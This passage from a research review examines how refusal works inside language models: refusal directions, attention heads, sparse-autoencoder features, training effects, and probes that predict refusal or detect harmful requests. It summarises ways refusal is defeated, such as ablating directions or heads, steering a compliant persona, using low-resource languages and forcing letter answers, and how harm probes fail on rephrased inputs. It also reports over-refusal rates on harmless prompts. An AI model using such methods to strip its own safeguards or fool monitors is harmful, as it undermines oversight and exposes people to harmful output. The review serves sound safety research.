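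Swapping the output of any single attention or MLP block between the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt hardly changed the model's tendency to refuse. Many blocks each contributed a little to the refusal direction. However, Tan found eight attention heads that carried information from the harmful word to the end of the prompt. Replacing these heads' activity with their activity on the harmless versions made the model comply with all three harmful requests. The reverse swap made it refuse only one of the three harmless requests.

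On a larger set of varied prompts, swapping the same eight heads did not reduce refusals. Tan suggests that they matter only when the harmful word comes last in the request. More generally, a circuit found on a toy dataset of closely matched prompts may be specific to their sentence pattern.

Tan also reports self-repair. After an intervention set the value along the refusal direction to zero early in the network, the value climbed back close to normal. However, Tan's measurements show that later layers add much of this signal even without an intervention, so some of the recovery would occur without self-repair. Self-repair would require those layers to add more than they do in an undisturbed run.

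Another of Tan's measurements suggests a simpler reason why refusal survives small losses. The value along the direction was about 4 on harmless requests and 11 on harmful ones, and clear refusals began at about 6. The model could therefore lose 5 of the 7 units separating harmful from harmless requests and still refuse, without any backup. The three-unit toy network behaved the same way. With this much surplus, removing a part that supplies one unit will not stop the refusal, even if that part does exactly what a refusal circuit should.

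*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), an independent study of small models, found a similar result for single heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept refusing whichever head Kwon removed. No single direction reliably controlled its decisions either, although a probe on the whole activation vector predicted them fairly well. But in SmolLM2, another small model, one direction was enough.

### Removing the direction layer by layer

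In 2026 a participant in an AI safety course repeated the 2024 direction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and added two variations. The original method takes the direction from the most effective layer and removes it everywhere. The first variation removed each layer's own direction from that layer, and the second did the same but skipped the most effective layer. On 100 harmful requests, refusals fell to 3% with the original method, 3% with the first variation and 2% with the second. The few refusals counted under the original method and the first variation were false alarms from keyword matching.

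The author concluded that no single layer is necessary and that refusal is redundant across layers. But the experiment disturbed every layer except one and found refusal gone, which supports only the claim that the spared layer can't preserve refusal by itself. To show that a layer is unnecessary, a researcher would have to disturb only that layer and find refusal intact. The result doesn't show redundancy either. Every layer passes the residual stream on to the next, so a signal that the researcher clears before and after the spared layer has little chance of reaching the output, whether or not refusal is redundant.

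The result shows that directions measured at many depths carry the refusal signal, so the choice of layer is not critical. But some directions were stronger than others. Removing the most effective layer's direction throughout the model pushed it much further from refusing than removing each layer's own direction from that layer.

### Features that wake up

The most direct evidence of backups in refusal comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They used sparse autoencoders to find features whose removal makes Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests, and tested them on 861 requests. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the model's probability of starting its response with "I".

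Many of the features that survived this pruning were not active on the requests for which they seemed critical. This was true of 77 of the 110 features in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Removing an inactive feature should do nothing, since its value is already zero. But when the team spared the inactive features and removed only the rest, the share of requests that got harmful answers was much lower:

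| Model | All selected features removed | Inactive features spared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 43% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 33% | 12% |

The inactive features must therefore have become active once the others were removed, and then helped keep the model refusing. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never produced harmful answers, so the selected set as a whole is not arbitrary. But that control included no random inactive features, so it is weaker evidence about the inactive ones.

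It is unclear what the dormant features represent. In Llama, 74% of them became active on formatting tokens, nearly always the token that marks the start of the text. About 31% had labels that mention punctuation or programming syntax. The dormant features may be a general response to disruption rather than spare detectors of harm. Forcing such features to high values did make Gemma call meditation harmful, and still higher values made it refuse to discuss the topic, but the features may never reach those values without being forced.

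These results don't settle the dispute between the backup and counterweight explanations. A sparse autoencoder sets weak features to zero, so activity that rises smoothly can look like a feature suddenly switching on. Researchers could check for this by gradually removing the active features and measuring the underlying activity.

In Llama, removing only a second set of related features led to harmful answers to 330 of 372 requests and made most of the first set much less active. If the second set were a backup for the first, removing it alone should have changed little, so the two sets seem more likely to work in sequence. In Gemma, the same removal produced only 8 harmful answers.

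### Persona and refusal

A part can also determine whether a model refuses without changing the refusal mechanism itself. Zhong and Li (2026) tested this kind of part in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They computed a direction for a "compliant persona" by comparing a model's activity when instructed to answer everything fully with its activity when instructed to withhold information. On 313 harmful requests, adding this direction reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

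In Llama, 42.2% of the responses were harmful and 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful. The latter were typically incoherent or off topic, and counting only refusals would not have distinguished them from compliance.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts as a gate that stops a refusal signal from reaching the model's output. When they also added the refusal direction in an early layer, Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests. Adding it in late layers raised refusals to 43–66%. But they had added the persona in a late layer, so it could only act from that layer on. The experiment doesn't show that a persona set by an ordinary prompt acts equally late.

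They then tried to undo the effect by removing the persona direction. Removing it in the layer where they had just added it restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but this mostly shows that subtraction reverses addition. Removing it two layers later is a better test. That restored the refusal rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%, so the persona's effect still depended on the persona direction after two more layers of processing.

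A bigger problem is that the contrast used to derive the direction is partly between refusing and not refusing, since one of the instructions for the non-compliant persona begins "Refuse to share any substantive information". The resulting direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a cosine of +0.65 in the same model for a persona direction derived from role-play. The two studies evidently use "persona" for different things.

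If refusal is one expression of a broader disposition, such as guardedness, then hedging and warnings should rise and fall with it, and ordinary refusals should depend on the persona direction. The second prediction failed in the one relevant test. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing a persona direction from OLMo 3 changed the decision on 1 of 100 requests, while removing a direction linked to moral judgement changed it on 12. The test used a different model and another definition of persona, so it is not decisive.

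For now, it seems better to treat refusal as a separate mechanism that a strong enough persona can mask, as packing material masks a glass's fragility. In Craver's terms, Zhong and Li changed the part and saw the behaviour change, but they did not record whether the part's activity differs during ordinary refusals. If it does, the case for a broader disposition would be stronger.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

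Researchers who call refusal distributed may be making any of four claims, and each can be true without the others.

| Claim | A simple case | Support from experiments on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Many parts contribute | A chain of twenty links, all of them needed | Strong in most models tested |
| Parts are redundant | Two smoke detectors on one siren | Good for surplus, weaker for backups |
| The parts depend on context | A different detector in each room | Moderate |
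| Refusal cannot be decomposed | No set of parts or directions smaller than the whole network explains it | Little |

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how widely refusal is spread. It identifies, in four models, the attention and MLP blocks that have to stop writing along the refusal direction before refusal ends. In each model, 10 to 13 blocks were enough (28% to 48% of the candidates). Stopping only these blocks from writing along the direction had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the whole residual stream at one layer.

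Siu and colleagues reasonably conclude that refusal is not diffuse, but a dozen blocks is still a lot, since each contains many attention heads or thousands of neurons. The spread also differs between models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the heads that write most strongly along the common refusal direction are concentrated in late layers in Llama and Qwen but scattered over middle and late layers in Gemma.

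When Siu and colleagues removed the direction only from the blocks outside their chosen set, harmful answers stayed rare in Gemma 2 2B (1.6%) and Phi-4-mini (3.3%) but reached 17.8% in Mistral Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. For the requests concerned, the higher figures are evidence against redundancy, although Siu and colleagues take them as a sign of it. If the chosen blocks could have compensated for the others, removing the direction from the others would have changed nothing.

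The components that refusal depends on seem to differ more between kinds of refusal than between topics of harm. Khindkar and Povarova found that removing the harm direction from an early layer of Gemma-2-9B had almost no effect on safety refusals, while removing it in the middle of the network had a large effect. Removing the direction for questions about the model itself had some effect even in the early layer. They note that the two kinds of refusal could have separate circuits, or separate detectors that feed the same circuit. By contrast, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that refusals across five categories of harm relied largely on the same small set of components.

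The claim that refusal cannot be decomposed rests mostly on failed searches. Tan doubts that a crisp circuit exists, but a search with three prompt pairs can't rule one out. The strongest evidence for the claim comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which kept nearly all its refusals after the direction measured at the end of the prompt was removed. This model reasons in writing before it answers, and that reasoning can change whether it refuses, so the decision may come after the point where the researcher measured the direction.

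### The case for a compact description

A defender of the direction account can accept that many parts contribute to refusal and that none is necessary. In an election with millions of voters, hardly any single vote is necessary, but one number, the tally, decides the result. The value along the refusal direction could similarly summarise what dozens of heads and neurons write.

Several results fit this reply. *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, a small personal project, found that removing any one direction only weakened refusal in that model, and that a few directions together described refusal better. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also found that activity at the last token before the response varies along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in each of four models. Anything that reaches the response through that position must therefore pass through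 few effective dimensions, however many heads write to it.

The reply works only if later layers respond to the tally alone. In Tan's experiment, harmful and harmless requests with the same value along the direction still differed in their tendency to produce refusal, so something else also affected refusal. Even with a perfect tally, a developer would not know which parts to protect when a model changes.

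A researcher could refute the distributed account for a given model by finding a single head, neuron or feature whose activity on harmless prompts, when swapped into runs on harmful prompts, ends refusal across many topics and sentence patterns. No study described here has found such a part. A direction doesn't count, because many parts contribute to it.

A second test is to remove random groups of contributing parts, each larger than the last. If refusal is evenly spread, it should continue until too few parts remain to support it and then collapse, almost regardless of which parts were removed. If it collapses only when the group includes certain parts, those parts are the mechanism or most of it. Frank's results for Phi-4-mini give some support to this second possibility, since which heads he removed mattered more than how many.

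## How refusal forms in training and differs between models

Whether a few parts of a network or many produce refusal probably depends on how developers trained it. Experiments on a finished model can show what refusal depends on now, but not how that dependence formed. For example, removing one direction might stop refusal in two models, even though fine-tuning attached refusal to a direction that already represented harm in one and created a new direction in the other. Counting refusals would not distinguish the two models, although the removal would also damage the first model's ability to represent harm. Researchers can tell such cases apart by computing the same direction at successive checkpoints to see when it appears and what it developed from.

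### Morality first, refusal later

Orion Reblitz-Richardson did this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and compared the history of refusal with that of the model's representation of morality. To measure moral content, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted average activations on neutral texts from those on moral ones, separately for stories about everyday actions, fables and short ethical judgements. The three resulting directions span a small space called the moral subspace.

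After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its fully trained form, and by the end of pretraining the cosine was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, lowering its cosine with the pretrained version to 0.757. Later training hardly changed it.

Refusal developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson computed one direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model and a refusal direction in the finished chat model. The cosine between the two was 0.155, while random directions with similar statistics rarely exceeded 0.070, so the base model did contain something faintly similar. Noise cannot explain the low figure, because each direction barely changed when the study recomputed it from half of the prompts. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction stabilized, but its cosine with the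 chat model's direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the base model was not slowly approaching the final direction.

The paper exaggerates the contrast by comparing 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.999 compares the moral subspace with itself at the end of pretraining, and the base model's refusal direction scores just as high on that comparison. The comparable figure is 0.757, which measures how much of the moral subspace survived fine-tuning. That is still far above 0.155, so the refusal direction seems largely new.

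Base models rarely refuse, so a direction computed in one mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The low cosine shows that the chat model's refusal direction differs from this harm signal. But fine-tuning could still have built refusal by connecting the base model's harm signal to a new output, so the mechanism may be only partly new.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) similarly found that in other model families, including Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, directions from base models had limited effect on refusal in the fine-tuned versions. Earlier work that it cites found that a chat model's direction also worked in the base model. One possible explanation is that pretraining already produces later layers that can turn the chat model's signal into a refusal, and fine-tuning makes the earlier layers produce that signal.

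The direction seems to appear during supervised fine-tuning. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested five released checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 60 harmful prompts. The base model hardly refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt, and removing the direction reduced those refusals. Removal reduced them considerably more at the later checkpoints, even though the direction had barely changed. Later training may therefore make refusal depend more on an existing direction. The stages differ in data and settings, so the comparison cannot show which part of the later training had this effect.

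### Why one direction can gain so much control

Labunets also offers an explanation for why refusal ends up so concentrated. Fine-tuning on an example refusal makes its first token more probable. Let w(k) be the vector that the network uses to score token k, p(k) the probability it currently gives that token, and r the token that opens the refusal. The gradient of the loss at the final activation is then

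g = Σ p(k)·w(k) − w(r)

Training pushes the activation roughly the opposite way, towards w(r) and away from the tokens the model predicted. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", w(r) is the same each time, so training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction. When the openings vary, it pushes them in different directions.

To measure this, Labunets uses the stable rank, which is 1 when a set of vectors all lie along one line and rises as they spread out. For the opening tokens alone it has a simple form:

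stable rank = 1 ÷ (share of refusals with the commonest opening)

The measure is 1 if all refusals open the same way, 2 if half of them share the most common opening, and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 openings.

Labunets then fine-tuned the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1 to 16 different opening phrases, and compared the versions at about the same refusal rate. With more openings, the activity that accompanied refusal was less concentrated, and removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals. This is good evidence that the wording of training examples can affect how compact the mechanism is. But the model was small and had already learned to refuse, and Labunets did not test whether removing several directions together would still eliminate refusals.

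### What refusal responds to

A model might refuse a request because of everything it represents about right and wrong, or only because of a simple sign of harm. Reblitz-Richardson tested which is true of OLMo 3 with an interchange experiment on 42 matched pairs of requests. In a typical pair, one request asks for help embezzling from an employer and the other asks for help keeping honest accounts.

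The experiment swapped activity between the two requests and recorded two values at the last token before the response. One was the value along the refusal direction. The other was the value along a direction that separates moral approval from disapproval. The study then confined the swap to the leading 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions of moral content and calculated

transfer(k) = (change from swapping k moral directions) ÷ (change from swapping everything)

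| Moral directions swapped | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Swapping a single harm direction had an effect on refusal of 0.33, at least as large as the effect of swapping all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal and bypasses most of the model's moral knowledge.

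That signal explains only about a third of the effect, since the transfer was 0.33. The contrast with judgement is also uncertain. The study estimated the gap at 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and calculated that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the matter. The levelling-off of refusal has better support, because it appeared in both batches of pairs, though more weakly in the second.

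The experiment also measured internal values rather than responses, and a change in the value along the refusal direction may not have changed what the model wrote. OLMo 3 refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intent in a related test, so there was little refusal to measure.

### Exceptions in other model families

The paper bases its causal claim only on OLMo 3. It includes smaller interchange tests on Llama and Qwen, and correlations for GPT-OSS, to check how far the result extends.

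| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence | Effect of removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | A narrow harm signal | Interchange, 42 pairs | Refusals fell from 57.5% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than the harm signal, but unclear how much | Interchange, 19 pairs | Refusals fell from 100% to 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Interchange, at an earlier layer | Refusals fell from 90% to 47.5% |
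| GPT-OSS-20B | Harm | Correlation only | 4% of refusals became coherent compliance |

In Llama, swapping moral directions affected refusal (0.85) about as much as judgement (0.79). Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. OLMo 3 and Qwen showed no clear loss. Weakening refusal can damage whatever else shares its direction, so a developer who weakened it in Llama could also damage the model's moral judgement.

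The 47.5% figure probably depends as much on the method as on the model. Other researchers nearly eliminated refusal in Llama-3.1-8B by removing one direction with a broader intervention than this study used.

Refusal also seems to become fixed at different depths in the two models. Halfway through Llama's layers, adding harmful content to a borderline request still raised the refusal value, but removing harmful content no longer lowered it. Removing it did lower the value a few layers earlier in Llama, and still did at the halfway point in OLMo 3. An experiment at the same layer in both models can therefore fall before refusal is fixed in one and after it is fixed in the other, and a researcher could mistake this difference in depth for a difference in what refusal depends on.

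GPT-OSS-20B remains the clearest exception to the direction account. The end-of-prompt direction failed there, and so did two directions taken from the model's written reasoning. The one from the last token of the reasoning flipped no held-out refusals, and the one averaged over the reasoning removed 88% of them only by making the text incoherent.

The evidence that the reasoning can change the decision comes from only 17 cases. When the reasoning contained an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. When it contained an argument that a harmful request was acceptable, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases.

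In OLMo 3, many components contribute to the single direction that controls refusal. The ten most important heads supplied 45% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and the top 67 supplied 80%. MLPs supplied over a third of the total signal.

### One model, several languages

The mechanism can also vary within a model. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Models like this often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a language with less training data. To find out why, Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, in English and five Indian languages.

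The model's middle layers represented harm almost identically in every language. The cosine between harm directions averaged 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English paired with an Indian language. The change that accompanied refusal came much later in the network and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction.

For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with harm. Each Indian language shared five to seven of these with English in a middle layer, but at most two in the last layer. They suggest that the model recognizes harm in a way shared across languages but uses different experts in each language to turn that recognition into a refusal, so refusal can fail in one language and not in another.

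The overlap between experts is only a correlation, and a simpler cause, a weaker harm signal in the Indian languages, may contribute to the gap. The signal was at least one and a half times as strong in English as in any of them. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened it throughout the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, and only 4% of harmless ones. We would expect this if the signal had been too weak in those languages, although strengthening it enough could also compensate for a fault later in the network.

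A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same loss of overlap between experts. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. These results are compatible with Wang et al.'s finding that a refusal direction from one language also works in others. Researchers can use a direction to control refusal in every language even if the model produces the signal less reliably in some.

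### The same base model, trained in three ways

The models in these comparisons differ in size, design, data and training all at once, so the comparisons cannot show which difference matters. Even successive Qwen generations differ in how much their top head contributes to refusal. To isolate the effect of training, Nguyen and colleagues started from three base models and trained each of them in three ways:

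- **Supervised fine-tuning** alone.
- **Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning**, in which the safety examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful.
- **Preference optimisation**, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

They then used interchange interventions to find the components with the largest effects on refusal. The table gives the results for two of the base models, with error rates on harmful prompts (many of them disguised) and on harmless prompts that sound alarming.

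| Base model | Training | Largest effects on refusal | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | One attention head, which opposes refusal | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning | One late MLP | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference | Spread over MLPs | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Supervised | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | 31.0% | 36.0% |
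| Gemma-2-9B | With reasoning | Two late MLPs with opposite effects | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The same base model can therefore develop quite different refusal circuits. A researcher who studied only the supervised version of Llama would conclude that attention heads matter most, while someone who studied the version trained with reasoning would conclude that an MLP does. Architecture matters too, since MLPs dominated in Qwen3-8B whichever training method the team used. In all three base models, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

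The training data varied along with the training method. Preference optimisation used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000, and the reasoning examples contained explanations written by GPT-4o. Nguyen and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so the experiment does not show how much two runs of the same method would differ. If two supervised runs produced circuits as different as those from different methods, the method would matter less than it appears to.

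Nguyen and colleagues argue that a developer would want three things from refusal training: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile parts, steering towards safety that leaves other abilities intact, and behaviour that small edits can correct. None of their methods gave all three. The first and third may be hard to combine in any model, because the redundancy that protects refusal from damage would also make a mistaken refusal harder to fix. In the supervised version of Gemma, steering a single head had little effect on harmful answers, as we would expect if many components have similar effects.

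### Choosing the level in advance

If training influences where refusal is located, developers could try to choose the location. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal depend on more attention heads. They fine-tuned four chat models on 256 harmful instructions and randomly silenced about half of the heads at each step, so the model had to learn to refuse no matter which heads were silenced. On harmless instructions, they left every head active to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

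Before this training, removing a moderate number of the heads most aligned with the refusal direction led to many harmful answers. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the team removed heads. The models also became more robust to harmful prompts designed to get past refusal. The original models gave harmful answers to 38% to 100% of these, depending on the type of prompt. After training, three of the four models answered at most 2%, but Qwen2-7B still answered 21% of one type. General test scores and refusals of harmless prompts changed little.

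Those comparisons use the original models as the baseline. A fairer baseline would be models given the same extra safety training with all heads active, because some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. The slower rise in harmful answers as heads are removed is more direct evidence that refusal had spread across more heads.

Spreading refusal over more heads may not spread it over more directions, because many heads could learn to write the same signal, as in the toy network of three voting units. Huang and colleagues removed heads, while Labunets removed a direction. A developer who wanted both kinds of redundancy might need to silence heads during training and vary the openings of the example refusals, and would have to test for each kind separately.

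So the best level at which to describe refusal may depend partly on training. Training on near-identical refusals favours a description in terms of one direction, while randomly silencing attention heads during training favours a distributed account. A developer who mainly wants to monitor and adjust refusal might aim for one known direction. A developer who publishes a model's weights might prefer redundancy because anyone can edit the model, even though redundancy makes mistaken refusals harder to correct. The evidence comes from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that developers can reliably choose between the two in a frontier model.

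Later training can also undo such a choice, and tests of the finished model may not show how easily this can happen. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One copy got ordinary web text, for example, and another got harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe replies. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability.

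The team then trained the copies further to make them more helpful. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Most of the protection disappeared when other web text followed the safety text, and nearly all of it disappeared when the last batch made up only about 0.01% of the earlier pretraining. The safety-text copy also refused harmless prompts more often.

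The copies shared a disposition to refuse but differed in how easily they would lose it in further training. Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so we don't know whether the difference was visible in the copies' directions or heads before that training. Until someone checks, a developer who plans to fine-tune another company's model has reason to ask what that model was trained on last.

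## How well internal readings predict refusal

The six copies of OLMo 2 refused about equally often until further training made their refusal rates diverge. Forecasting how later training will change a model is hard, but predicting its next response should be easier. After the model processes a request, a developer can use a reading from inside it to predict whether it will refuse. The reading might be the value along a refusal direction, the activity of a few heads, or the output of a probe trained on the whole activation vector. Such a reading can predict well even if the account of the mechanism behind it is poor, because it only needs to correlate with refusal.

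### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can score well because the activations contain the property, or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and then trained the same kinds of probe on labels that assigned each word a part of speech at random, so that only memorising could produce a high score.

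selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues describe the control for labelled inputs in general. For refusal, it would mean shuffling the labels "refused" and "answered" among the requests.

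Random-label controls don't reveal when a probe relies on a real but shallow cue. If most harmful requests in the training data contain words like "bomb", a probe that detects only those words will have high selectivity. To detect this problem, researchers have to test the probe on requests from a different source.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful requests in seven open models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets, but recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other benchmarks. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on the original data.

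The team then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these requests harmful. Rewording the harmless versions mostly corrected the errors, which suggests that the probes had learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

That is a serious problem for probes trained this way, but the activations may still contain a better signal. The harmful and harmless training sets differed in phrasing as well as content, so a probe could tell them apart by phrasing alone. Frank's probes for political topics stayed accurate on categories missing from their training data. Training on closely matched pairs of requests, and testing on new categories of harm, would make a probe less likely to rely on the wrong cue.

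### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

The probes in *False Sense of Security* were trained on labels that describe the request, but predicting refusal requires labels that describe what the model did. The two kinds of label agree on easy requests and disagree on many of the requests a developer would most like to predict. A perfect harm detector would have wrongly predicted refusal in the 21% of cases where the models tested by Li, Wang and colleagues complied with a harmful prompt.

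*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) describes a probe trained on a model's actual responses. The prompts included disguised harmful requests, ordinary chat and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. The model refused about 52% of them. Using activations from the end of the model's reasoning, the probe predicted with 89% accuracy whether the model would refuse. That accuracy is well above guessing but below the near-perfect scores of harm probes on familiar data.

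Some of that accuracy may come from the wording of the prompts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) measured how much activations improve on predictions made from the question alone, though for questions that models can't answer rather than harmful ones. A small model asked about an event after its training data ends may admit ignorance or make something up. Kazei trained a probe to predict which, using activations from just before the first word of the response. Kazei then counted only the probe's improvement over the best of four classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words and topic.

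The probe's margin over the best baseline was 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2, which is within the noise, but on two other sets of questions it was 18 to 25. So the probe's advantage depends on the questions as well as the model. Small margins also overstate that advantage, because Kazei chose the probe's best result from many layers and compared it with the best of only four baselines.

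Kazei's results for Qwen also show that predicting refusal well doesn't identify a unique refusal direction. The probe's direction was 63 degrees from the difference of averages and at least 50 degrees from two other candidates, one from a sparse autoencoder and one found by optimisation. Pushing the activations along any of these three candidates made the model open most of its invented answers with a refusal phrase. Only about a third of the responses were refusals, and the share was the same when Kazei simply made the response start with that phrase. A reading that predicts the opening can therefore still fail to predict whether the full response is a refusal.

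### A signal that drops before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can take readings at thousands of positions. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* trained its probe on only the last token before the answer. The 256 training examples were harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its output the refusal score.

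In models that often answer harmful requests, the score rose, levelled off at about the same height as in safer models from the same family, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens of the reasoning. The drop came at the marker that closes the reasoning, and this marker is the same for every request. Models that refuse reliably showed little or no drop. A developer who read the score halfway through the reasoning would therefore have predicted refusal for many requests that the model went on to answer.

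To find the cause, the researchers ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the point where the score dropped. A small share of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered the score. Silencing 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. With no heads silenced, two of the models gave harmful answers to about 31% and 32% of requests on one benchmark.

The probe selected these heads, so the rise in its score after their removal is unsurprising. The fall in harmful answers is better evidence that the heads matter, but without a matching test on harmless requests, it could also come from the model refusing every request or producing nonsense.

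The researchers conclude that the models intend to refuse and that these heads suppress the intention. But every harmful request in the probe's training data was refused and every harmless one answered, so the probe could have learned to detect harm, refusal or a mixture of both. Since Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the two separately, a high score in the middle of the reasoning may only show that the model has recognised the harm, and it may never have intended to refuse.

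When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. This suggests that the reasoning influences the decision, but it fits both explanations. Training the probe on harmful requests that the model answered, as well as those it refused, would help to separate them. So would checking the probe at each position where researchers plan to use it, because its 95% accuracy applies only to the final token.

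The drop is useful for choosing training examples, even if its meaning is unclear. The researchers chose the 700 examples with the largest drops from a training set of about 40,000 and fine-tuned two models on them. Harmful answers on the same benchmark fell to 5% and 3%, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set.

### Refusal when the answer must be a letter

Changing the answer format can alter both refusal and the internal reading. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used 3,668 questions that test for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question in an open form and in a multiple-choice form that required a single letter.

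Llama refused about 10% of the time in the open form, and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice form refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its open runs. The requirement to give only a letter reduced refusals more than the list of options did.

In Llama, the cosine between the activations and the refusal direction also changed with the question format. On often-refused questions, it was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and about 0.04 in the multiple-choice form, compared with 0.03 for harmless prompts and 0.34 for plainly harmful ones. Because the signal that normally precedes a refusal barely rose above the harmless level in the multiple-choice form, Llama seems better described as disposed to refuse open questions than as having a general disposition that the format masks. The difference in Qwen was much smaller and was based on only 67 refused questions.

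One weakness is that a cosine depends on the whole activation vector h, and not just on its value along the refusal direction r̂:

cosine = (r̂·h) ÷ (length of h)

If the multiple-choice format adds activity in directions orthogonal to r̂, h gets longer and its cosine with r̂ falls even though r̂·h stays the same. Reporting r̂·h as well would show whether the refusal signal itself had weakened.

Epifantsev and colleagues also removed the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, but these heads account for only a small part of the effect, and the same experiment did not restore refusal in Qwen. A multiple-choice test can show what hazardous knowledge a model has, but it poorly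 predicts how often the model would refuse to share it.

### Detectors in deployment

AI companies already use internal readings at scale, though to detect harmful use rather than to predict refusal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. They compared several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge the same requests from the text:

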